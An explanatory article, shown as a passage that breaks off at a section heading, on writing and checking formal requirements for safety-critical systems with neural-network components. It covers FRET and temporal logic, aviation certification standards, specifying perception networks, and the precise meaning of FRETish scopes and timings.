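# Formal requirements for safety-critical systems with learned components: realizability checking, simulation and test generation

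## Why requirements are checked before a safety-critical system is built

A requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, precisely enough that somebody can later judge the finished system by it. Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* gives an example from a public set of challenge problems by Lockheed Martin: "The altitude hold autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected." A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or destroy the vehicle, and its engineers may write thousands of such sentences. Formal requirements tools translate them into temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about how signals change over time, so that a computer can examine the requirements before there is a system to test. NASA's Ames Research Center develops one such tool, the open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool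 (FRET).

Requirements written only in English can be ambiguous. Another requirement in the Lockheed Martin set says that an autopilot must latch a pull-up when readings exceed the sensor limits, provided that the pilot is not in control and the system has no failures. Mavridou asks whether requirements of this kind apply "every time these conditions hold or only when they become true". If the conditions hold for ten seconds, the first reading requires a response at every instant of that period, while the second requires one at the start and leaves the rest unspecified. Two programmers could therefore build different autopilots from the same sentence, and each could defend the result. More broadly, *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a review of four projects that used the tool, counts knowing which properties to specify among the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

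Before the code exists, engineers can use the tools to check whether a requirement means what its author intended, check whether some implementation could satisfy all the requirements for every allowed input (if so, the set is *realizable*), and derive tests from the requirements. These tasks are more important and more difficult when part of the system is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in a camera image. Nobody wrote down line by line what such a network does, so the requirements on the network and the parts around it are the main written account of what the system should do.

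### How aviation ties code to requirements

In civil aviation, requirements come first because the rest of certification depends on them. The governing document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the American body RTCA publishes jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE. It dates from 2012. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C*, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a means of compliance, and it is broadly compatible with its predecessor, DO-178B.

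Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, uses DO-178B to show how safety analysis leads to software requirements. Engineers start with the whole aircraft and identify hazards, such as fire in the cargo hold, and remedies, such as a system that automatically detects and suppresses fires. That system can also fail or create new hazards, so they analyse it too. They continue down to components, including software, whose internals they don't analyse further for safety. They write requirements for these components and demand that the implementation be correct with respect to them. Rushby concludes in the slides *Aircraft Software Certification* that "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety".

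Regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, and they use a figure of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as an aid to judgement. For software, DO-178B requires more evidence of correctness when failure would be more serious, but doesn't require anyone to measure the failure rate. It sets 66 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 for Level D. Rushby calls the link between evidence and failure rate a conundrum, since it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. But the evidence is only as good as the requirements it refers to, because if a requirement is wrong, even a perfectly conducted process will produce software that is wrong in the same way.

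Requirements must therefore be traceable. Engineers must be able to follow them from the system level to high-level software requirements, then to low-level ones and source code, and back again. Tests also trace back to requirements. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a missing requirement is a sign that the product may not fully meet its goals, and an extra one is a sign that it may contain features nobody needed.

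At Level A, engineers must also derive the tests from the requirements, but they must measure coverage on the code, using a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Roughly, the tests must show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. Rushby points out that, besides making the testing thorough, this rule forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code's branching structure, because tests drawn from vague requirements will not reach every branch. It also exposes code that no requirement accounts for, which might run in circumstances nobody foresaw.

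Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, can replace some of the testing. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that this was cost-effective at the two companies it describes. But a proof, like a test, takes the requirements as given. Neural networks pose a further problem, because engineers can't trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Separate standards for machine learning are meant to address this.

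### What a late requirement error costs

The usual argument for catching requirement errors early is about money, and here the evidence is shakier than its popularity suggests. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, a NASA-led study, took the cost of fixing a requirements error during the requirements phase as one unit and estimated what the same error costs later:

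| Phase in which the error surfaces | Relative cost of the fix |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing or build | 7–16 |
| Integration and test | 21–78 |
| Operations | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The estimates were meant for large projects, such as a complex spacecraft or a military aircraft, and combined three methods, one of which was based on a hypothetical project.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are delayed issues harder to resolve*, looked for the same escalation in the logs of 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. Developers on these projects had recorded their working time to the minute. A defect that came in with the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve if the requirements review caught it, 33 minutes in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The statistical tests could not separate those differences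 from noise. Menzies and colleagues also went through the earlier literature and found that most of it leads back to a few data sets from the 1970s. Of nine cost comparisons that the NASA paper cites from other authors, they judged that only one had real project data behind it. (They do accept the NASA paper's own figures, from five projects, as evidence.)

Probably little of this carries over to aircraft. The median project lasted 61 days with a team of six, many of the products were web portals or banking systems, and the data stop at delivery, where NASA's largest figures begin. Every project also used a development method designed to remove defects early, and the institute that created it employed two of the paper's four authors. The authors acknowledge that the effect may persist in high-assurance software. However, one of the cases they cite against a steep rise is a million-line, safety-critical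 missile defence system, where the cost of fixes rose only slowly through implementation and test. A large cost penalty for late errors in flight systems is therefore plausible, but a factor of 1,500 is not a sound basis for a budget.

A better reason to check requirements is that many software failures in operation come from omissions rather than coding mistakes. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. It attributes 40% to missing code, because nobody had anticipated the situation or nobody had written the requirement. One of these is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, whose software misinterpreted a sensor signal as a landing and shut the engine down too soon. Only 16% were ordinary programming errors. In 85% of the incidents, the software kept running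 and produced wrong output, which is harder to detect than a crash.

These shares depend on yes-or-no judgements, which Prokop calls subjective, made with hindsight about incidents that left good public records. But they agree with older evidence from inside projects. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied safety-related errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. Prokop reports that requirements were the most common source of these errors.

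Requirement-based testing can miss errors caused by missing code, because tests derived only from the requirements are not designed to cover a case that no requirement mentions. Prokop gives the example of F-22 fighters that met a software error at the international date line on their first deployment in 2007. She leaves open whether somebody should have written a requirement about crossing the date line or whether a test under realistic flight conditions was the better way to find the fault, though she thinks that requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. Checking requirements helps with part of this problem, because an engineer who sees an unexpected combination of inputs may realise that a requirement is missing, but the tool cannot determine what conditions the aircraft will meet.

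Lutz and Mikulski observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of spacecraft and similar systems continue to discover requirements after the requirements phase, into deployment and beyond. The engineers will therefore need to repeat their checks, so a check that takes weeks of expert labour is of limited use.

### Inputs, outputs and traces

Consider an aircraft that taxis by camera. Its brake controller has two inputs and one output, each of them either true or false:

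- *o*: an obstacle is ahead.
- *c*: the control tower clears the aircraft to move.
- *b*: the aircraft brakes.

An *input* is a value that the component observes but cannot set, and an *output* is a value that it sets. Engineers using FRET make this distinction explicitly, which Mavridou describes as the system monitoring its inputs and controlling its outputs. The *environment* is everything outside the component's control that sets its inputs. Here, it includes the other vehicles on the taxiway and the controller in the tower.

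Time advances in steps called *ticks*. A *trace* lists the values of all inputs and outputs at each tick. The first three rows of the table below are a trace of six ticks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In this trace, the tower clears the aircraft, an obstacle appears at tick 2 and leaves after tick 3, and the aircraft keeps braking until a new clearance arrives at tick 5.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
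|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o* (obstacle) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* (cleared) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* (brake) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X *o* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F *o* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G ¬*o* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| O *o* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H ¬*o* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining rows give the value of five temporal formulas at each tick. The symbol ¬ means "not". Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard temporal logic, apply to traces that never end, so the values at tick 5 are assumed to repeat forever.

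X is the *next* operator. X *o* is true at a tick if *o* is true one tick later, so its row is the row for *o* shifted one place to the left. F stands for *eventually*. F *o* is true if *o* is true now or at some later tick, so it holds up to tick 3, the last tick with an obstacle, and fails afterwards. G stands for *always*, meaning "from now on". G ¬*o* is true if no obstacle is present now or at any later tick, so it becomes true at tick 4. The rows for F *o* and G ¬*o* are exact opposites on any trace, because "never from now on" is the denial of "eventually".

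Two further operators cover the current tick and all earlier ones. O, or *once*, is true if its argument is true at any of these ticks, so O *o* becomes true at the first obstacle and stays true. H, or *historically*, is true if its argument is true at all of them, so H ¬*o* is true until the first obstacle and false from then on.

Past-time formulas are useful because a program that monitors a running aircraft has data only about the past. At tick 1 it can compute O *o*, but F *o* depends on an obstacle that has yet to appear. If the obstacle never appears, the program can never declare F *o* false, because the obstacle might still come later. Some analysis tools have the same problem with requirements that something eventually happen. A common remedy is to add a deadline, such as "within ten ticks", which a finite trace can violate. FRET produces a future-time and a past-time formula for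 each requirement, and it can attach time limits to the operators in both.

The taxiing aircraft has two requirements:

- **R1:** G(*o* → *b*). Whenever an obstacle is ahead, the aircraft brakes.
- **R2:** G(*c* → ¬*b*). Whenever the tower clears the aircraft to move, it does not brake.

The arrow means "if … then" within a single tick, so *o* → *b* is false only when *o* is true and *b* is false. The G in front means the implication must hold at every tick. R1 allows braking without an obstacle, so tick 4 of the trace does not violate it. Each of the two requirements looks harmless on its own.

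### From a sentence to a set of tests

Typically, an engineer rewrites an ordinary English requirement in the tool's restricted English, and the tool translates that into temporal logic. The engineer then edits short traces on the screen to see where the requirement is true or false, and often rewords it as a result. Once each variable is labeled as an input or output, the tool can check whether any implementation could meet all the requirements. If none could, the tool identifies the conflicting requirements, and someone has to decide which one to relax or drop. The tool generates test cases from the repaired set, and it can also export the formulas to other programs that verify a design model or monitor the finished system. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) takes this last approach, turning a FRET requirement into a monitor for a robot.

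These steps predate FRET. A poster, *SPEAR* (2014), describes two earlier tools that together already covered many of them. The SCR (Software Cost Reduction) tool let engineers write requirements as tables relating monitored to controlled variables, and it included a simulator and a test-case generator. The Requirements Analysis Tool (RAT) checked whether a set of requirements was realizable, whether it ruled out unwanted behaviour, and whether it still allowed the behaviour that the engineers wanted. The last check guards against requirements so strict that they prevent the system from doing its job. SpeAR, the subject of the poster, added a library of patterns for common temporal requirements. It treated each requirement as the set of traces that satisfy it, so the behaviour of the whole system is the intersection of those sets. Its analysis engine could not handle requirements that something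 "eventually" happen with no time limit, so its developers added a deadline.

FRET drew on SpeAR and several other tools, including the commercial STIMULUS, in which engineers assemble requirements from phrases. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, presented the first release in 2020. That release mainly helped users understand what their requirements meant, by explaining each one in words and diagrams and letting users simulate it. The realizability check was still under development. By 2025, version 3.0 of NASA's *FRET* could also detect conflicts between requirements, generate tests from them and measure how well the tests covered them. Engineers have since applied the tool well outside NASA's field, and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which is about a robot that helps people to dress, lists uses in aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

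## Deciding what to require of the learned component and of the system around it

Requirement R1 for the taxiing aircraft, G(*o* → *b*), treats *o* as an input, as if the brake controller had direct access to the fact that an obstacle is ahead. On an aircraft that taxis by camera, the controller has only the report of a neural network that processes the images. Let *d* be true whenever the network reports an obstacle. An engineer can now place a requirement about obstacles at four levels:

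| Level | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole aircraft | The aircraft never hits an obstacle. | Positions of the aircraft and the obstacles |
| Controller | G(*d* → *b*): it brakes whenever the network reports an obstacle. | Signals inside the aircraft |
| Learned component | G(*o* → *d*): the network reports every obstacle. | The network's reports and the truth about obstacles |
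| Data | The training images show vehicles, people and animals, by day and by night. | The images and their labels |

The requirements on the controller and the network together imply R1, because every obstacle leads to a report and every report leads to braking. Engineers can program the controller and check it by ordinary means, so most of the doubt is about the network's requirement, G(*o* → *d*). If the network misses an obstacle, the aircraft may violate R1 even though the controller works correctly. Satisfying R1 doesn't guarantee that the whole aircraft meets its requirement, because the aircraft may brake on ice and still slide into the obstacle.

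Engineers have to write down what they assume about the world as well as what they require. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses Zave and Jackson's scheme for this, written *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*. If the assumptions about the environment (*D*) are true and the machine meets its specification (*S*), then the requirements (*R*) hold. In the paper's example, a car must let people cross the road safely. The paper assigns detecting the crossing to the perception component and stopping to the braking component, and it records the assumption that the crossing is visible. In thick fog that assumption is false, so the argument for safety fails however good the braking logic is.

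### Why "detect every pedestrian" has no formula over pixels

The requirement "the aircraft stays within 3 metres of the centreline" translates directly into temporal logic as G(|*y*| ≤ 3), where *y* is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres. Instruments can measure *y*, so a program can check at every tick whether the aircraft complies.

"Detect every pedestrian" is harder to formalize. It can be written as G(*p* → *d*), where *p* means that a pedestrian is ahead and *d* now means that the network reports one, but *p* has to be defined in terms of the network's input, which is an image. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and nobody can write a condition on those numbers that is true for exactly the images that show a pedestrian. Such a condition would already be a perfect detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

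Defining a concept in words doesn't close the gap either. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from engineers at Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) give the example of a dictionary that defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary then refers the reader to "human", and each definition uses another term that needs defining. They point out that any non-mathematical definition has this problem. It is more serious for learned components because engineers tend to use them where the concept is far from the available data.

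A person can still tell from an image whether *p* is true, and a simulator has the value of *p* because it placed the pedestrian in the scene. Engineers can therefore test G(*p* → *d*) on examples, even though they can't derive it from the pixels. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification, and in some cases may be the only way to specify the function. The data must then meet the same standards as written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency.

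The data must also represent the conditions in which the system will operate. According to the white paper, no one can demonstrate that a sample does this without knowing how those conditions are distributed. Treating the data as a specification also shifts decisions to the people who label the images. They must decide thousands of times whether someone on a scooter or half hidden behind a van is a pedestrian.

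### What engineers have required in practice

To find out how requirements for learned components differ from others, Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023), in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, collected real ones from academic and industrial sources. A follow-up by Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, gives the numbers. The researchers analysed 770 requirements by hand, all from missions and industrial case studies that use AI components, and reduced them to 14 patterns, which are sentences with blanks for the specific parameters and values. The follow-up prints four of them:

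- The software achieves an average value of X for a parameter.
- It estimates a parameter to within ±X with Y% confidence.
- Engineers verify the requirement by averaging the parameter over N repetitions.
- The software detects a condition which implies that some event is probable.

Most of the requirements they collected involve probabilities, although the follow-up gives no exact share. For conventional software, an analysis normally returns a plain yes or no. With averages and confidence levels, the verdict also depends on how much testing the engineers do, so a requirement is incomplete without the N in the third pattern. Suppose a component must succeed in 90% of attempts but succeeds in only 80%. It will still reach nine or more successes in ten repetitions about 38% of the time, but its chance of reaching 90 or more in 100 repetitions is below 1%.

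The follow-up also lists requirements for TaxiNet, a system for taxiing an aircraft without a pilot's control. Its neural network receives camera images of the runway and predicts the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. The aircraft must stay within a specified sideways offset from the centreline 95% of the time, and it must never veer off the sides of the runway. Both requirements apply to the aircraft and don't mention images, so their formulas are over position. Allowing occasional deviations from the centreline but no excursions off the runway is a sensible way to grade requirements.

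The engineers put the percentages in a separate attribute, not in the sentence itself. "95% of the time" has at least two readings, and a test of one reveals little about the other. If it refers to ticks, every run of 1,000 ticks may include 50 outside the permitted offset, possibly all in one stretch. If it refers to runs, 19 runs out of 20 must stay within the offset from start to finish, while the twentieth may be outside it for any length of time.

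For a similar project at NASA Ames, called R-RAV, the researchers worked with the developers on requirements for the network itself. One is that the network must output an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. Another sets a minimum accuracy on both the training and test data. A third is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an image's pixels must not significantly change the output.

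Only the first of these is an ordinary temporal formula, G(−90 ≤ *a* ≤ 90), where *a* is the angle. A programmer can enforce it by clipping the output to that range, but a network that always outputs zero would also satisfy it. An LTL formula describes one trace at a time, so it can't express accuracy, which is a property of a whole dataset, or robustness, which compares the outputs for two images. FRET has traditionally had no way to state probabilities, though its developers are adding a field for them.

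### Three ways to specify perception

The most common approach is to require a certain accuracy on a dataset. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a literature review, describes measures such as precision and recall as critical acceptance criteria for machine learning. For a pedestrian detector, recall is the share of real pedestrians that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Such a requirement is easy to check, applies to the network alone, and gives the people who train the network a clear target. It also avoids having to define a pedestrian, because the labels serve as the definition.

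However, a network can score well for the wrong reason. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when models used a common set of chest scans as the healthy comparison group. Those scans came from children, so the models learned to tell children from adults.

A model can also score well and still produce absurd outputs. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe ROAD-R, a set of 22 driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at the same time. Six detectors trained on the videos broke one or more rules in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever the confidence threshold. This figure counts every broken rule equally, so it doesn't measure danger, and none of the six designs could take the rules into account. But it does show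 that training for accuracy alone doesn't make a model follow rules that people find obvious. In a separate experiment on predicting diabetes, the lowest-scoring type of model least often broke the rule that a patient's risk can't be lower over a longer period than over a shorter one.

Rules of this kind are useful additional requirements because engineers can write them in logic without defining any object in terms of pixels. They can't replace accuracy requirements, because a detector that consistently reports a red light as green breaks none of them.

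An accuracy figure also doesn't show how errors cluster, which may be a more serious weakness for a safety engineer. If a network misses 5% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten images in a row is about 10⁻¹³. But successive camera images are almost identical, so a network with the same accuracy that misses a child in one image may well miss the child in the next nine, leading to a collision.

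Another approach is to require tolerance to changes in the image. For a network *f* with a numerical output and a particular image *x*, a typical version of local robustness is:

|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *δ* for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than *ε*.

This is an exact formula over pixels, and it doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian or even a label. But it compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network that misses the child in *x* satisfies the formula if it also misses the child in every *x*′. Small per-pixel differences also represent outdoor conditions poorly, since fog or low sun can greatly change the whole image.

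Engineers can improve on this by basing the requirement on human performance. They would measure how much fog, blur or darkness an image can contain before people begin to misjudge it, and then require the network to remain correct up to that point. The requirement then relies on human judgement for the ordinary meaning of "pedestrian", and engineers can test it with altered images. However, each kind of change needs its own experiment with people, and the requirement covers only the changes that somebody thought of. Matching human performance may also be too weak a requirement for some detectors, such as one on an aircraft flying at night.

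The remaining option is to require nothing of the network and place every requirement on the whole system. "The aircraft stays on the runway" is what passengers and regulators care about, can be written as a formula, and lets designers compensate for a weak network with a slower speed or a second sensor. But the people who train the network get no target of their own, and they can't test the requirement until the controller and a model of the aircraft exist. A failed test doesn't show which part was at fault, and earlier results no longer apply if the controller changes. Certification also depends on breaking requirements down to the level of components.

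A mixed approach seems best, in which engineers state the safety requirement for the whole system and derive from it how large the network's error may be. Suppose the network outputs an estimate *ŷ* of the aircraft's true offset *y*, and the controller steers by the estimate. Since |*y*| ≤ |*ŷ*| + |*y* − *ŷ*|, the aircraft stays within 3 metres of the centreline if the controller keeps the estimate within 2 metres and the network's error never exceeds 1 metre. The second condition, G(|*y* − *ŷ*| ≤ 1), is a requirement on the learned component that engineers can test wherever the true position is available. Unlike a bare requirement of 95% accuracy, it is derived from what the system needs to be safe.

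This derivation works only if the error bound always holds. If it holds just 95% of the time, a wrong estimate can steer the aircraft off course, and the aircraft will stay off course for a while after the estimates recover. So a network that meets its error bound 95% of the time doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will be on course 95% of the time. To find out how often the aircraft will be on course, engineers have to analyse the network, the controller and the aircraft together, as researchers have done for TaxiNet.

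### Refining requirements after failures

Giunchiglia and colleagues argue that engineers should define requirements before collecting any data, and adjust them as difficulties arise during development. Bennaceur and colleagues' framework, REAL, provides a procedure for making these adjustments. Engineers search for situations in which the system breaks a requirement, work out what the failures have in common, and then decide whether to change the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions. They discard failures that occur in conditions the system isn't intended for, such as extreme fog, and then search again.

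They tried this on a simulated car with two parts, a trained pedestrian detector and a programmed braking controller. The requirement that the detector always detects pedestrians failed in several ways. It consistently missed children, it sometimes reacted late to an adult in bright clothing, and in 50% fog it missed every child. The researchers varied size, clothing and weather on purpose. The assumptions behind the requirement included that pedestrians are visible, but left their size and clothing implicit. The researchers then compared several remedies:

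| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Detection score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog up from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8%, without retraining |

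The first result is further evidence against relying on accuracy, because the score rose by 17% and the system still failed the safety requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the late braking to slower processing, but the larger network took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else was probably involved. The last result supports placing safety requirements on the system, since a change to the controller removed most of the collisions without changing the detector.

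The researchers also rewrote the requirements, replacing "Always detect pedestrians" with several statements that engineers can test. These include limits on visibility, explicit thresholds for confidence and processing time, and a graded requirement for braking when the detector is uncertain.

The 8% collision rate is uncertain because it comes from only two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as a quarter. The detector was first trained on a general image collection, and the extra examples of children came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the simulator's graphics. The researchers don't claim that their search finds all failures, and they say they can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the remedies.

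The procedure also carries a risk, because redefining the intended conditions to exclude a failure takes much less work than collecting data and retraining. An engineer under pressure could exclude fog, then dusk, then children in dark coats, until the system meets its requirements but only in conditions too narrow for it to be useful. REAL leaves these decisions to people and makes them traceable, so a reviewer can at least find out who excluded what and why.

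### What the standards ask for

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill the gap that learned components leave in traceability. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their August 2025 slide presentation on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By then, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for the working group lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

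The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude components above assurance Level C, those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. If a wrong output from the network could by itself take the aircraft off the runway at speed, designers would have to add other protection before they could use the standard.

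Under the draft, engineers set system-level requirements that guide model performance, data quality and the development process. The draft groups the models and the data processing they need to run into a single unit called the *machine learning constituent*, which is where the conventional process ends and the new one begins. It equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. It also treats a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These two positions are compatible if engineers fix the threshold and the amount of testing in advance.

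In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system level. It therefore also wants evidence about the data, including how developers selected and labelled them and whether they represent the operating conditions. The paper says authorities should also ask what the system must not do and whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline situations.

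EASA is still changing its guidance. It published Issue 2 of its concept paper in March 2024 and proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human is present. In November 2025, the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving toward requirements for individual fields of aviation. Road vehicles have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024.

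EASA also expects developers to define the operating conditions twice, once for the whole system and once for the learned component. The second definition, the component's *operational design domain*, also guides data management. But Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, notes that EASA gives no format or method for writing either definition. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes and formal notations for both. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) discusses a technique from the car industry that divides the domain into small regions, each with bounds on the safety-relevant parameters, and links each region to its own validation tests.

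A domain in this form is useful for formal requirements tools because its bounds can become assumptions in temporal logic. If *v* is visibility in metres, the assumption that it never falls below 800 is G(*v* ≥ 800). Such formulas cover only the parameters that someone has written into them, and the assumptions for the simulated car had left a pedestrian's size implicit.

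## Writing the requirements in structured English and translating them into temporal logic

A limit such as *v* ≥ 800 is easy to write in temporal logic. Most requirements also specify when they apply, what triggers them and how soon the system must respond, and engineers who write those formulas by hand often make mistakes. In FRET they write FRETish instead, a restricted English whose sentences consist of fields in a fixed order. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the current version, which has seven fields. This requirement on the taxiing aircraft's detector uses all of them:

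*in taxi mode whenever obstacle the detector shall with probability >= 0.9 within 10 ticks satisfy reported*

| Field | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in taxi mode | The periods in which the requirement applies |
| Condition | whenever obstacle | What triggers the need for a response |
| Component | the detector | Which part of the system must comply |
| Shall | shall | That the sentence is an obligation |
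| Probability | with probability >= 0.9 | How likely a timely response must be |
| Timing | within 10 ticks | When the response must come |
| Response | satisfy reported | What must then be true |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required. The variables "obstacle" and "reported" keep their shorter names, *o* and *d*, in the formulas below.

### Scope and condition

A scope refers to a mode, which is a phase of operation such as taxiing or landing. There are eight options. A requirement can apply before, after, in or outside the mode, or to the whole run if it has no scope. The other three options are "only before", "only after" and "only in".

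These words are easy to misread. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) defines each scope as a list of intervals on the trace. Its prose describes "after" as strictly after the last point at which the mode holds. But in its formal definition, the interval starts when the mode first ends and continues to the end of the trace, even if the mode returns. For an aircraft that taxis, flies and taxis again, "after taxi mode" therefore covers both the flight and the second taxi.

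The "only" scopes prohibit something outside the mode and require nothing inside it. FRET negates the response and replaces the timing with its opposite, so "eventually" becomes "always" and vice versa. "Only in landing mode the aircraft shall eventually satisfy reverse_thrust" means that the aircraft never uses reverse thrust outside landing mode. If the engineer writes "always" instead, the aircraft may use reverse thrust in flight, as long as it is off for at least one tick of each period outside landing mode.

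The condition field is where an engineer has to choose between two readings of R1, the requirement that the aircraft brakes when an obstacle is ahead. "Upon *o* the controller shall immediately satisfy *b*" becomes

G((¬*o* ∧ X *o*) → X *b*) ∧ (*o* → *b*)

and "whenever *o* the controller shall immediately satisfy *b*" becomes

G(*o* → *b*).

With "upon", the requirement triggers only when *o* changes from false to true. ¬*o* ∧ X *o* is true at the tick before the obstacle appears, and X *b* requires braking at the next tick. The final part, *o* → *b*, covers an obstacle already present at tick 0, which has no earlier tick. An aircraft that brakes for one tick and then rolls into the obstacle satisfies this formula. With "whenever", the aircraft must brake at every tick with an obstacle, which is what R1 should mean.

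The past-time version of the "upon" requirement is shorter and is equivalent to H((*o* ∧ ¬Y *o*) → *b*). Here Y *o* means that *o* was true one tick earlier, and Y *o* is false at tick 0 because there is no earlier tick.

"Whenever" is a recent addition to FRETish. FRETish treats "when", "if" and "where" as synonyms of "upon", although an English reader could take any of them to mean "upon" or "whenever". If a requirement has a scope, "upon" also triggers when the condition already holds at the start of an interval, so an obstacle that is already ahead when the aircraft enters taxi mode triggers the requirement.

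The altitude-hold requirement from the Lockheed Martin set shows how easy it is to choose the wrong combination. In slides on FRET, NASA translates it as "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". By Conrad and colleagues' definition, "always" extends from the first trigger to the end of the scope, which here is the end of the run, so the autopilot would have to keep holding altitude after the pilot had switched it off. "Whenever … immediately" is closer to the English sentence, which requires constant altitude "whenever altitude hold is selected".

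### Timing

FRETish has ten timings. Each one specifies where the response must hold, counting from a trigger at tick *t*:

| Timing | Where the response must hold |
|---|---|
| immediately | At *t* |
| at the next timepoint | At *t* + 1 |
| always | At every tick from *t* to the end of the scope interval |
| never | At no tick from *t* to the end of the interval |
| eventually | At some tick from *t* to the end of the interval |
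| within *n* ticks | At some tick from *t* to *t* + *n* |
| for *n* ticks | At every tick from *t* to *t* + *n* |
| after *n* ticks | At no tick from *t* to *t* + *n*, and then at *t* + *n* + 1 |
| until *s* | At every tick from *t* to the last one before *s* holds |
| before *s* | At some tick from *t* on, before *s* holds, if *s* ever does |

These timings differ when a mode ends early. If the aircraft leaves taxi mode before ten ticks have passed and the response hasn't occurred, a "within 10 ticks" requirement is still satisfied under Conrad and colleagues' definition. An "eventually" requirement is violated, because the response has to come before the mode ends. "Eventually" is therefore stricter in a mode that lasts only a few ticks, even though it sounds laxer.

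"After" requires more here than it does in ordinary English. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* gives the lung ventilator requirement "when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation", where "!" means "not". Under the definition in the table, resumeVentilation must be false once the 15 minutes are over. It must also be true throughout those 15 minutes, which a reader could easily miss.

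If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually". *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) reports on an aircraft engine controller for which the team first wrote 14 requirements, all without a timing. One of them is "if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)". Its formula only requires the controller to meet its objectives at some tick after the fault begins, whereas an engineer would read the requirement as saying that the controller must keep meeting them during the fault. The team's later, more detailed requirements all have an "until" timing.

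### How FRET builds the formula

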